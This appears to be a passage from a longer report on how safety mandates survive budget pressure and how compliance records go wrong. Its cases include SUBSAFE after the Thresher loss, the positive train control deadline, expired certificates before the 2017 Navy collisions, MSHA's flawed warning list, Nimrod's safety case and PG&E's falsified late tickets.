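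Figures are more reliable for events that are hard to hide. Airlines can hardly conceal an accident that destroys an aircraft, but they have more freedom over what to report as an "incident", meaning a hazard that does no serious damage. Rose found that airlines reported only 1 to 5% as many incidents on international flights as she would have expected from their domestic ones, probably at least partly because the FAA was less likely to notice an unreported incident abroad. She also found that large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which might mean more hazards or just more honest reporting. Accidents and deaths are rare, however, so a study that uses them instead needs decades of data to find anything.

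Even accurate injury records mostly count sprains, bruises and cuts, so they are a poor guide to programmes meant to prevent rare disasters. The low injury rate at Texas City was misleading in this way. The unplanned reactor events that Hausman studied are more closely related to catastrophic risk, but she notes that nobody can measure that risk directly. The breaches of safety rules in the mining research and the violations in the buyout research come nearest to showing whether firms obeyed a mandate, but neither shows whether a particular programme, such as flight-data monitoring or pipeline inspection, kept its funding.

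### When pressure harms safety and when both improve

How soon an owner loses money from neglecting safety seems to matter most. A company that needs slightly more profit by December gains from skipping maintenance in November, because most of the resulting injuries will happen after the quarter ends. The owner of a reactor may lose more from one long shutdown than it could save on repairs. The same pressure to earn money therefore discourages safety at the first company and encourages it at the second.

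The source of the pressure also matters. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its lenders gain a say in how it is run. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), the cost-cutting lenders then impose makes workplaces more dangerous. A private-equity fund also cuts costs, but it profits if the company is worth more in several years, while a lender mostly wants its money back. The fund therefore has more reason to pay for improvements with delayed results, such as the fall in injuries, which took two years to appear.

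The effect on safety also depends on how a firm becomes more productive. If workers lift each box once instead of three times, the firm saves wages and they strain their backs less often. If a mine gets more coal by hurrying the same crew, injuries are likely to rise too. A savings target set only as a percentage can be met either way, and hurrying workers is usually quicker.

Regulators probably influence the outcome too. Rose suggests that the FAA may have supervised the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety when profits fell. Hausman thinks her result depends heavily on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe reactor, because without that threat an owner would lose much less by neglecting the plant. She also doubts the result would hold for a plant about to close permanently. Its owner has few future profits to protect and might skip some repairs, so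 inspectors would have the most reason to visit in the plant's last years.

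## Mandated programmes that kept their resources

The US Navy keeps a submarine in port if its safety certificate lapses, so it soon loses the use of a boat if it neglects the safety work. In 2008, Congress set American railroads a deadline for installing automatic braking. They finished five years late, but they equipped every mile the law covered. The Navy's surface ships in Japan also needed certificates, but commanders let them sail after many of their certificates had expired, and in 2017 two of these ships had collisions that killed 17 sailors.

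### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

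Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the Navy allowed ultrasonic testing of these joints only if it did not delay the boat, so the shipyard tested just 145. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been. The Navy therefore had evidence of the danger before Thresher's final dive.

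### How SUBSAFE works

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It aims only to keep water out of the boat and to get the boat back to the surface if water gets in. Other safety programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy lists the structures and equipment on which those two aims depend, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to everything on the list. The Army, by contrast, made flight-data monitoring part of a much broader system.

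For each job on a listed part, the people who do the work must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record or pressure test result, and sign to certify that the work met the requirements. Other people review this evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. Without it there is no certificate, Sullivan said, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A shipyard that loses the record of a weld has to prove the weld again. The Navy would not accept a general policy on welding as evidence, whereas written policies were accepted in the gas-detection example. The evidence still depends on people signing honestly, and someone did falsify strength tests on steel for Navy submarines.

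Three offices share control of certification. A project manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and compliance. If a part falls short of a requirement, only the technical authority, a group of engineers whom the Navy formally appoints to set standards in their specialities, can grant a waiver, which is formal permission to operate without meeting the requirement. A third office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. When the project manager presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the other two offices must be present and agree, and any of the three can halt the process until someone resolves a problem.

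By contrast, the leader of the Nimrod team at Britain's Ministry of Defence was responsible for both savings and airworthiness, and fewer people were left to check his decisions.

SUBSAFE's auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and installed equipment after construction or a major overhaul. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including contractors and Navy headquarters. Because these audits include headquarters, they are more likely than the Army's battalion inspection was to find a programme that senior officials declined to fund.

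Certification also has to be maintained. Anyone who opens a certified system must document the work and show that the system is fully restored. Critical equipment needs inspection at set intervals, and only a shipyard can do some of these inspections.

### Submarines that stay in port

The Navy does not have enough shipyard capacity for all this work. It planned to start overhauling the submarine USS Boise in 2013, but the yards were full. According to the defence news site TWZ, Boise last went to sea in January 2015 and lost its certificate to dive in 2017. The Navy retired it in April 2026 and moved the overhaul's money and workers to other submarines, according to its announcement, *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (2026).

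Boise was an extreme case of a common problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Navy Readiness* (2026) that attack submarines spent 8,906 days in port between fiscal 2016 and 2025 because they were no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard could take them. That total excludes submarines waiting to be scrapped. It is equivalent to two or three submarines sitting idle for the whole decade, in a fleet that now has 44. Crews and upkeep for the idle submarines cost about $2 billion. The yearly total peaked at 1,518 days in 2022 and fell to 166 in 2025.

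These submarines needed more than one kind of certificate, but SUBSAFE probably explains much of the lost time, because a boat that cannot get into a shipyard will eventually miss inspections that only a shipyard can do. Admirals and members of Congress then notice the shortage of shipyard capacity because submarines are unavailable. A certificate that expires on a fixed date therefore shortens the grace period in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap.

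### What the record of losses can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate five years after the programme began, so the Navy evidently took some time to apply the certification rule to every boat. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause of the sinking that the programme would not have addressed. When he testified in October 2003, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

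If the old rate of loss had continued, the Navy would almost certainly have lost a certified submarine within 40 years. But the old average goes back to the submarines of 1915, and later boats would probably have been safer even without SUBSAFE. If better designs and training alone had reduced losses to one every 20 years, the Navy would have had about a 14% chance of losing none in 40 years. The chance of losing no certified submarine would have been somewhat higher, because few boats were certified in the early years. The record is therefore consistent with SUBSAFE being either very effective or only moderately helpful.

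SUBSAFE also declined in the 1980s, but the record of losses did not reveal it because no certified submarine had sunk. After a run of equipment failures and poor audit results, the Navy had a group of senior engineers and managers review the programme at its submarine facilities. They found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals. Audits by the independent safety office, which the Navy had set up in September 1985, helped expose the problem. The Navy found and corrected the decline without a disaster of its own, which is arguably better evidence for SUBSAFE than the record of losses, although the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

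Budget pressure has affected SUBSAFE too. Contracts and work orders for submarines include its requirements, so much of its cost is part of the price of building or overhauling a boat. The engineers and auditors at headquarters are easier to cut. From 1998 the Navy hired more than 1,000 engineers to make up for downsizing and an ageing workforce, but the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress he was still concerned that further cuts would leave too few people to support and oversee submarine work. He was responsible for some of that work, so he had reason to ask for more staff, but he was also admitting a weakness in a programme he was there to praise.

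### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically if it is about to hit another train or take a curve too fast. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required it on 41 railroads by the end of 2015. According to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*, these railroads included the seven largest freight railroads, Amtrak (the national passenger railroad) and 28 commuter lines. The industry put the cost at more than $10 billion, and the freight companies had to pay their share themselves.

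Many lines were not ready as the deadline approached. In October 2015, about two months before the deadline, Congress extended it by three years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, also had to give up to two more years to any railroad that met six conditions.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Original deadline |
| End of 2018 | Extended deadline, with up to two more years for railroads that qualified |
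| 30 June 2019 | PTC running on about 50,300 of nearly 58,000 required route miles (87%) |
| 30 September 2020 | About 223 route miles left |
| 29 December 2020 | PTC running on all 57,536 required route miles |

The 2019 figure comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) and the others from its announcements in 2020. Railroads wrote their own quarterly progress reports, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) published the results. Although the reports were self-written, the main figure was the miles of track on which the system was running, which is harder to inflate than a count of plans or training courses. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) also certified that each system met the technical requirements.

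### Whether the extensions were a defeat

An extension is in effect a temporary waiver for a whole industry, and this one contributed to three deaths. On 18 December 2017, almost two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve at DuPont, Washington, killing three passengers. The NTSB concluded that a working PTC system would have prevented the accident. It reached a similar conclusion about an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia that killed eight people in May 2015, but that was seven months before the original deadline, so the extension played no part in it. According to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020), the NTSB has said that PTC could have prevented numerous fatal crashes over the years.

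The extension may also have rewarded delay. Railroads that had spent heavily to be ready by 2015 gained little from the extension, while those that had waited kept their money for longer. Any company that expected Congress to extend the deadline would have had good reason to go slowly.

Money was only part of the reason for the delay. Railroads run trains on each other's tracks, so their systems had to work together, and no company could finish that part of the job alone. If Congress had kept the 2015 deadline, railroads would have had to choose between breaking the law and stopping trains on many of their main lines. Stopping them would have done a lot of economic damage and moved some traffic to roads, where it could have caused deaths.

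The mandate seems to have survived, though with a serious delay. Congress postponed the deadline but kept the requirement, attached conditions to the last two years and set a final limit, which the railroads met. The railroads had to ask publicly for more time and Congress had to vote on it, whereas the Army never had to ask for an extension because the Pentagon's instruction on flight-data monitoring had no completion date. But this is evidence only about installing equipment once. Railroads will have to maintain PTC for decades, and a 2020 deadline does not protect the maintenance budget.

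### Expired certificates in the surface fleet

The Navy also certifies the crews of its surface ships in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (May 2015) warned that ships based overseas were so busy that they had trouble keeping their crews trained. In *Navy Readiness* (2017), John Pendleton, a GAO director, gave Congress updated figures. The planned schedule for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States set aside 26% of their time for training, while the schedule for those based in Japan set aside none. The crews in Japan trained during operations or in the short gaps between them.

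| Date | Expired certificates, cruisers and destroyers based in Japan |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | 7% |
| June 2017 | 37% |
| September 2017 | 41% |
| November 2018 | 9% |

By June 2017, more than two-thirds of the expired certificates were at least five months out of date. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates in areas that included seamanship. That month, a collision involving the destroyer USS Fitzgerald killed seven sailors, and in August ten more died when USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-733*, a senator citing press reports said McCain's certificates had expired in six of ten key areas and Fitzgerald's in all ten.

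The ships could sail because the Navy had a procedure for waiving the requirement. Officers, including the local commanders who needed the ships at sea, reviewed the risk and approved a plan for managing it. Each waiver may have seemed reasonable, since a crew can still steer a ship just after its certificate expires. But the ships' schedule set aside no time for crews to renew their certificates, so waivers became routine.

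The Navy had known about the problem since 2015, when the Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation and reported that it had drawn up new schedules for ships based overseas. When GAO asked again in August 2017, the schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review, and no ship was using them.

The Navy had made the problem worse in the early 2000s by cutting crew sizes to save money, without an analysis that supported the cuts. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week as a result. The smaller crews could not maintain the ships properly, and the extra running costs eventually exceeded the savings on pay.

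Current certificates might not have prevented the collisions. A fully certified crew can still make a fatal mistake, and ships that spend more time in crowded waters have more chances to collide. But the Navy later found that training deficiencies, overwork and fatigue had all contributed. It also certified crews based in the United States before they deployed, with few exceptions, so crews could meet the standard when the schedule allowed time for it.

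### Recovery since 2017

After the collisions, the Navy required several senior officers to approve any ship that sailed uncertified. Pendleton (2018), in *Navy and Marine Corps*, reported that by November 2018, 9% of certificates in the Japan-based group were out of date, and fewer than 3% on ships in operational use. The Navy reached these levels in 14 months, which suggests that easy waivers had contributed a good deal to the earlier lapses.

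The underlying shortages have proved harder to fix. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the average shortfall in enlisted crew grew from 8% of required posts in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. In a 2020 survey, 14% of officers said they had slept at least seven hours a day on their latest deployment, and 67% said they had slept five hours or less. The Navy has carried out four of GAO's eight recommendations. It has tested ways of monitoring fatigue but cannot expand them because they have no dedicated funding. It expects to decide how to fund a solution by September 2027.

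GAO closed its 2015 recommendation on schedules as implemented, noting that by February 2026 the Navy was following a new operating plan and tracking the readiness of ships based overseas. But by May 2026 the Navy had carried out only one of 11 recommendations that GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) made about crewing data. Senior officers could restrict waivers almost immediately, but finding and training thousands of sailors takes money every year.

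### Why SUBSAFE and PTC lasted

The table compares the surface fleet before the 2017 collisions with the two programmes that lasted.

| | SUBSAFE | PTC | Surface-fleet training before the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop operations? | Any of three offices could withhold a submarine's certificate | The regulator could act against a railroad that missed the legal deadline | Commanders, who were also under pressure to keep ships at sea |
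| Was the money separate? | Apparently not, but contracts and work orders included the requirements | No, freight railroads paid from their own budgets | Apparently not, and the schedule included no training time |
| Was the requirement all-or-nothing? | Yes for each submarine, though engineers could excuse a particular part | Yes, every required mile needed a certified system | No, a ship could sail with some or all certificates expired |
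| Who could grant waivers? | Engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule | Congress, then the regulator under conditions set by law | Officers who included local commanders |

Comparing three cases can only suggest explanations, especially when they were chosen for their outcomes. The cases also differ in many other ways. Submariners vividly remember Thresher, and their annual Navy training includes a recording of a collapsing hull. PTC is equipment that a railroad installs once, whereas a crew's skills fade and its members leave.

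Who holds the power to grant waivers seems to matter more than separate funding, which neither SUBSAFE nor PTC clearly had. A squadron commander who refused a waiver for a destroyer might have had to find another ship for the mission, whereas an engineer who refuses one for a submarine does not. The Navy's quick recovery after it gave this power to more senior officers supports this explanation, although two fatal collisions had also made everyone more careful.

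Strict requirements are probably easier to enforce when they stop only a small part of an operation at a time. The Navy can manage with two or three attack submarines in port. Enforcing the PTC deadline in 2015 would have stopped trains across much of the country at once, and Congress extended it. The Navy could have held back uncertified destroyers one at a time when only 7% of certificates had expired, but by 2017 most of the ships had expired certificates.

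The power to stop operations may not be essential either, since the Air Force's flight-data programme has lasted, apparently without any power to ground an aircraft.

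## How compliance records go wrong without deceit

The US Navy can keep an unsafe submarine in port only if its records show which submarines are unsafe. Such records can be badly wrong even when nobody lies, and three of the errors described below were discovered only after people had died. Software can drop entries, reviewers can use a definition that excludes the events that matter, and two databases can classify the same accident differently. Staff can also lose track of a repair they ordered, or leave an entry unchanged long after the facts have changed. In several of the cases, the individual entries were largely accurate, and the error arose when someone selected, classified or combined them.

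### A mine missing from a warning list

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects American mines. Since 1977 it has been able to take tougher action against a mine with a pattern of serious violations, and in 2007 it began using a computer program to find candidates for such action. The program checked each mine's record over the previous 24 months against ten criteria, such as whether inspectors had found serious violations at a rate at least 25% above the national rate for similar mines.

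In September 2009 the program produced a list of 15 mines that left out Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia. On 5 April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. About a week later, MSHA announced that a programming error had wrongly kept the mine off the list, which MSHA had by then relied on for about seven months. According to Insurance Journal (2010), the program had missed eight of the mine's citations (formal notices of rule violations).

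MSHA's director said the error had no effect on the accident, because the mine had improved without a warning. It is hard to know whether he was right, but being listed often had very little effect. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010) followed the mines the program listed.

| Stage, 2007 to 2009 | Mines |
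|---|---|
| The program listed the mine | 89 |
| MSHA sent a warning letter | 68 |
| A district manager recommended a formal notice | 9 |
| MSHA issued a formal notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

A warning letter would have brought a full inspection of Upper Big Branch, probably by early 2010. The mine could then have avoided a formal notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average. The error therefore probably prevented an inspection, but MSHA probably would not have closed the mine even without the error.

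The inspector general could not confirm MSHA's account of the error, because MSHA had not kept copies of the old data needed to rerun the program. MSHA had little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake. It also said the error had affected no other underground coal mine, a more convenient claim that nobody could check either.

The auditors found three more errors. The program could count cancelled citations and citations that belonged to a mine's previous owner. A spreadsheet formula also added up the wrong columns for non-coal mines. When the auditors ran the program on data from May 2010, it listed 17 mines. Their corrected version listed 21, including five coal mines that the original had missed.

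The original program missed mines even though all three errors make a mine's count too high, possibly because of a criterion that kept a mine on the list only if its citations in the latest year were at least 70% of those in the year before. Suppose a mine had 60 citations in the latest year and 100 in the year before, but half of the 100 belonged to a previous owner. Counting all 100 gives 60%, so the program would drop the mine, even though counting only the present owner's citations gives 120% and would keep it on the list.

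The inspection records seem to have been sound, as the auditors tested a sample of the data that the program used and found no problems with its accuracy. They blamed MSHA for building the program without the testing and documentation that are normal for important software. The published criteria also misstated the threshold for an underground mine as "at least" 20 serious citations, whereas the program required more than 20, as MSHA said it had intended.

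MSHA also left ten coal mines off its warning lists on purpose. Managers worried about the time needed to monitor each mine, so in one round they gave written instructions to list no more than one mine per field office and three per district. The effect on the record was similar to that of an error, because someone who saw only the final list could not tell whether a missing mine had passed the screening or had failed it and been left off because of the limits. Eight of the ten mines later reduced their rate of serious violations, and two got worse.

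### 874 alerts and no near collisions

An FAA system scans radar data for aircraft that come close to each other. It scores each encounter by the aircraft's current distance, likely closest distance and closing speed, and sends the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent them 874 alerts from the area around Reagan National Airport. The reviewers classed none of these as near midair collisions, according to the NTSB, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

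The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Near this airport, pilots often had permission to keep clear of other aircraft by eye, so a helicopter and an airliner could pass very close together without breaking any rule. An FAA manager also acknowledged that reviewers could judge the chance of a collision differently. Some of the 874 alerts came after the collision in January 2025, and many of the others may have been harmless.

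The number of dangerous encounters depends heavily on the definition. The table gives several counts that the NTSB collected for the area around the airport.

| What is counted | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Automatic alerts sent to FAA reviewers | June 2022 to May 2025 | 24 |
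| Helicopters on two of the local routes within 500 feet of an aeroplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Automatic instructions to airline pilots to avoid a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 1.6 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that reviewers classed as near midair collisions | June 2022 to May 2025 | 0 |
| Reports in the Army's near-miss system | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

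None of these can be taken as the true figure, because a pass at one nautical mile may be routine and pilots can report only what they notice. But zero is hard to defend when helicopters were coming within 500 feet of aeroplanes more than once a week.

Another of the airport's statistics left out the part of the approach where airliners and helicopters were closest. Airline pilots there received instructions from cockpit equipment to take avoiding action 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, which made the airport look safer than most. But the equipment does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, and the helicopter routes near the runways were lower than that. The Army battalion's 94% score may have left out the missing programmes in much the same way.

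The FAA also had radar data that could have shown helicopters flying too high. After the accident, analysts examined 13 months of flights along the stretch of route where the aircraft collided and estimated that about half had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. This supports the argument for flight-data monitoring but weakens the case that the Army needed a new system of its own to detect this hazard, because the FAA already had the evidence and had not used it to look for the hazard.

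At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that they had missed these signs. The investigators recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events. A fixed definition would allow comparisons between airports and years, but the choice of distance would matter. With a threshold of one nautical mile, reviewers would have about 390 cases a month from this airport alone and might again dismiss nearly all of them.

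### Accident data that don't fit together

In August 2017 the safety centres of the US Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to give the Pentagon 35 items of data about aviation accidents in a standard form. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that by May 2018 each centre was collecting only 11 to 17 of them as agreed. The centres recorded most of the others in their own formats and did not report the rest.

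For example, the agreement called for each centre to assign each accident one of 20 types, such as a midair collision or a wildlife strike, but the Army chose up to three from its own list of 102. Suppose an Army helicopter loses engine power, hits a wire and lands hard. The Army could correctly enter all three events, but a Pentagon analyst then has to pick one. If the analyst picks the engine failure, the Pentagon's count of wire strikes will be one too low, although nobody has entered anything false. Pentagon officials told GAO that this kind of translation took a lot of time and could introduce errors. It is unclear how many errors it caused.

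Some data were missing because the services and the Pentagon disagreed about who should have them. None of the centres reported the human errors that had contributed to accidents, although the Department of Defense considers human error the leading cause. Army and Air Force officials said that the Pentagon had no clear right to this information under existing instructions. The Pentagon could therefore see whether accidents were rising, but not whether crews in different services were making the same mistakes.

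Data on training may also have been recorded selectively. An Air Force official said investigators might not record a pilot's recent flying hours unless they thought the hours were relevant to the accident. An analyst later checking whether pilots with few hours have more accidents would then find the hours mostly in cases where investigators already suspected a link, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

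In May 2008 the Pentagon ordered the services to collect a minimum set of standard data, so the mismatch in their data lasted at least ten years. GAO found it during a review of helicopter training. Each service had built its system separately and upgraded it to suit its own needs, which was sensible for that service. The 2017 agreement had no means of enforcement, so a centre could ignore it without penalty.

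### Accident recommendations and open hazards

After an accident, investigators recommend changes, and someone has to check whether units make them. Army and Air National Guard helicopters had 298 non-combat accidents in the ten years to September 2021, and 28 Guard members died. The Army did not reliably track the resulting recommendations, so it could not readily show how many its units had implemented, and the number they lost or ignored is unknown. GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023) recommended that the Army set up a system to track each recommendation until units had carried it out.

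In September 2025, two and a half years after that advice, an Army official gave GAO screenshots of a new reporting system that tracks recommendations until they are implemented. GAO then marked its own recommendation as implemented. The screenshots are good evidence that the system exists, but weaker evidence that units are making the changes. GAO had a better basis for closing another recommendation, on evaluating Guard crews in flight, because Army documents showed that evaluations had more than doubled between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

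A third recommendation, to assess whether helicopter units have enough safety staff, is still open. The Army expects to finish a staffing study by September 2028. In 2023, other duties left safety officers little time for safety work, and a tracking system depends on people having time to follow up its entries.

A record can also be accurate without prompting anyone to act. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use the Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* that the office in charge of the aircraft had identified 79 risks since 2010 and that 34 were still unresolved in June 2025. The office had accepted six of these, which were general hazards of military flying such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

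The office correctly listed these risks as unresolved, but no one was responsible for regularly reviewing progress, and some fixes involved difficult engineering and shifting funding priorities. After an Osprey crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023, investigators found that the office had not passed on what it had learned from earlier assessments of the gearboxes that drive the rotors.

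The list of 79 risks was also incomplete. Osprey units named maintenance and aircrew problems, such as overworked maintenance staff and inexperienced crews, among their top safety issues. The office left these off the list because it considered them outside the scope of its process, since the services manage their own personnel and training.

MSHA had a comparable gap in how it handled mines that received a warning letter. Most of their operators submitted a written improvement plan, which gave them up to 90 days before the deciding inspection instead of 60. The plans that the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General sampled ranged from one page to more than 80. MSHA did not approve the plans or check whether the operators carried them out. It did count violations at the next inspection, which is arguably a better test, but it could not tell whether the plans had contributed to any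 improvement.

### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had three phases. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, while the ministry's savings programme was weakening its airworthiness system.

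A log listed each hazard with an assessment of its risk and a status. An "open" hazard still needed work, and an "unclassified" one had no risk rating. According to Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review, when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Some were both, including hazard H73, the risk of fire from a hot-air duct near the fuel system. The ministry's team and QinetiQ nonetheless signed the work off.

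Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to carelessness and poor oversight. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a fairly junior person without supervising him properly. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and this turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

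He judged BAE Systems' conduct at the handover more severely. He found that the company had given its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. This was not an innocent error, but it succeeded partly because of the oversights. A reviewer who had read the hazard entries would probably have noticed how much work remained.

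The faulty safety case had been in place for about two years when XV230 caught fire in September 2006, and the investigations that followed made its defects public. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Earlier engineers had missed the same design flaws, but the safety case team had already recorded H73 as a hazard and only had to assess it properly.

### Entries that go out of date

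A correct entry can become outdated within a year, or an entry can arrive too late to be useful. On 15 March 2010, an inspector at Upper Big Branch collected samples to check whether the mine had spread enough powdered limestone, which stops coal dust from exploding. MSHA's laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after the explosion, and MSHA cited the mine on 13 April, so the violation was missing from its records for four weeks. A trial of a portable testing device caused part of the delay. But while the laboratory normally took two or three days in spring and summer, it could take two to three weeks in autumn and winter, when cold, dry air raises the risk of an explosion and inspectors send in more samples.

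Many more entries were out of date at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. After approving a drug, the FDA can require the company to keep studying it, and a database shows whether each study is on schedule. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2015) drew on the FDA's evaluation of about 1,400 studies it had requested or required between March 2008 and September 2013. More than half of the FDA's reviews of companies' reports on these studies were late. Some studies listed as pending or ongoing were in fact delayed. FDA staff updated or corrected the status of about 500 studies during the evaluation.

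That figure of 500 is only a rough guide to the number of errors, because it relied on what staff remembered and the FDA could not determine why they had made each change. But a contractor that began reviewing an older backlog of studies in 2008 had found a similar pattern. The database listed 63% of these studies as pending before the review and 14% after it. For more than 500 of them, companies had also sent in final reports that the FDA had not yet reviewed. Out-of-date entries can therefore make companies look either more or less compliant than they are, whereas people who falsify records usually do so to make compliance look better.

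The FDA's evaluation attributed the problem to an error-prone process. Staff typed in data by hand, companies' reports did not link automatically to the drug applications they concerned, and managers supervised important steps only loosely. Officials also said that, because of their workload, they put assessing potential safety problems ahead of recording them. That seems reasonable day to day, but it left managers unable to see the overall position. The inspector general of the FDA's parent department had reported in 2006 that the FDA could not readily tell whether studies were progressing, so the problem lasted for most of a decade.

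Stricter record-keeping rules made the FDA's list of potential safety problems with drugs already on sale less complete. In the year after the FDA began requiring a structured review by several kinds of specialist for each problem on the list, staff entered about two-thirds fewer new ones. According to the GAO report, staff found the extra work burdensome, especially for simple problems. The evaluation identified 144 missing problems that probably belonged on the list, although this was partly a matter of judgement. A manager who saw only the drop in entries might have concluded that drugs were becoming safer.

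The FDA has since changed both systems. In 2018 it began checking the data on studies every month and added staff to do this. It introduced new software for tracking potential safety problems in 2020, improved the study database in 2022 and gave staff new summary reports in 2023. GAO has closed both of its recommendations as implemented.

In fiscal 2024, 70% of the open studies that the FDA required were on schedule, compared with 80% of those that companies had agreed to do but that no law or regulation required, according to RAPS, a professional association for drug and device regulation. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* explains the distinction. The required studies may be harder to do, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies are more diligent about voluntary commitments. The percentages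 also depend on up-to-date entries, because a study can still count as on schedule if the company misses a deadline and nobody updates the database.

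## False records, and behaviour that changes under observation

FDA staff let entries go out of date because they were busy with other work. At the utility PG&E, staff who could not mark buried pipes on time entered false notes so the jobs would not count as late. A laboratory director at a foundry falsified tests on submarine steel for 32 years. Accurate records can also be misleading, because people may behave better while someone is measuring them.

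### Late jobs recorded as on time

When someone in California gives notice of plans to dig, PG&E has two working days to mark its pipes and cables at the site, unless the excavator agrees to a later time. Each notice creates a "ticket", and PG&E's software recorded whether staff met the deadline.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Investigative Report into the Operations and Practices of Pacific Gas & Electric* (2018) describes how staff kept tickets from being recorded as late. An employee about to miss a deadline could enter a note that the excavator had agreed to a new start time, without having reached the excavator. One job in August 2015 was due at 7:00 a.m. At 6:44 an employee entered a new start time of 6:30 the next day, which the excavator had not agreed to.

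PG&E's auditors had found this practice in records from September 2009. They warned that it made performance look better than it was and might lead PG&E to understaff the work. In October 2012 a vice-president wrote that the official on-time rate was 99.2%, but that supervisors put it at about 60%. The department was short of staff, and PG&E estimated that turnover had reached 80% over two years.

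Until December 2012, the number of late tickets affected supervisors' bonuses. A manager then told them the link had ended and the company wanted to see "real late tickets" so it could staff each area properly. But from 2013 to 2016 a new director demanded zero late tickets, and supervisors passed the pressure on to the staff who marked the pipes. The department reported 3,385 late tickets in 2015 and 44 in 2016. The director credited meetings, tools and training, and told investigators that he had not personally known of any falsification.

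*Presiding Officer's Decision* (Allen, 2020) reports a recount by consultants, who found that PG&E may have had as many as 170,135 late tickets between January 2012 and February 2017. PG&E's records showed 34,998. The difference of 135,137 is an upper estimate, because the consultants' method was more likely to overcount late tickets than to undercount them. It is also unclear how many of the inaccurate entries were deliberate. Employees made some in good faith, and a software fault that stopped the clock whenever someone opened a ticket may have caused others.

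PG&E said the violations were not intentional and that it had not meant to mislead anyone, according to ABC10. But it also conceded that employees had intentionally falsified some tickets. Both statements could be true if senior managers knew nothing about the falsification. However, Allen found that top managers failed to fix the problems even after learning of them, and the California Public Utilities Commission said PG&E had given it counts that the company knew were inaccurate.

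Late marking contributed to 67 cases in which excavators hit PG&E's gas lines, although Good Morning America reported that nobody died. In one 2014 case in San Jose, a PG&E employee left the excavator a message about an hour before the deadline and recorded that the excavator had not responded. The backhoe operator waited the required 48 hours, saw yellow markings possibly left over from an earlier job, and assumed he could start. He dug by hand until he found a steel pipe, which he took to be the gas line. It was an electrical conduit, and his backhoe then hit the gas pipe about two feet further down.

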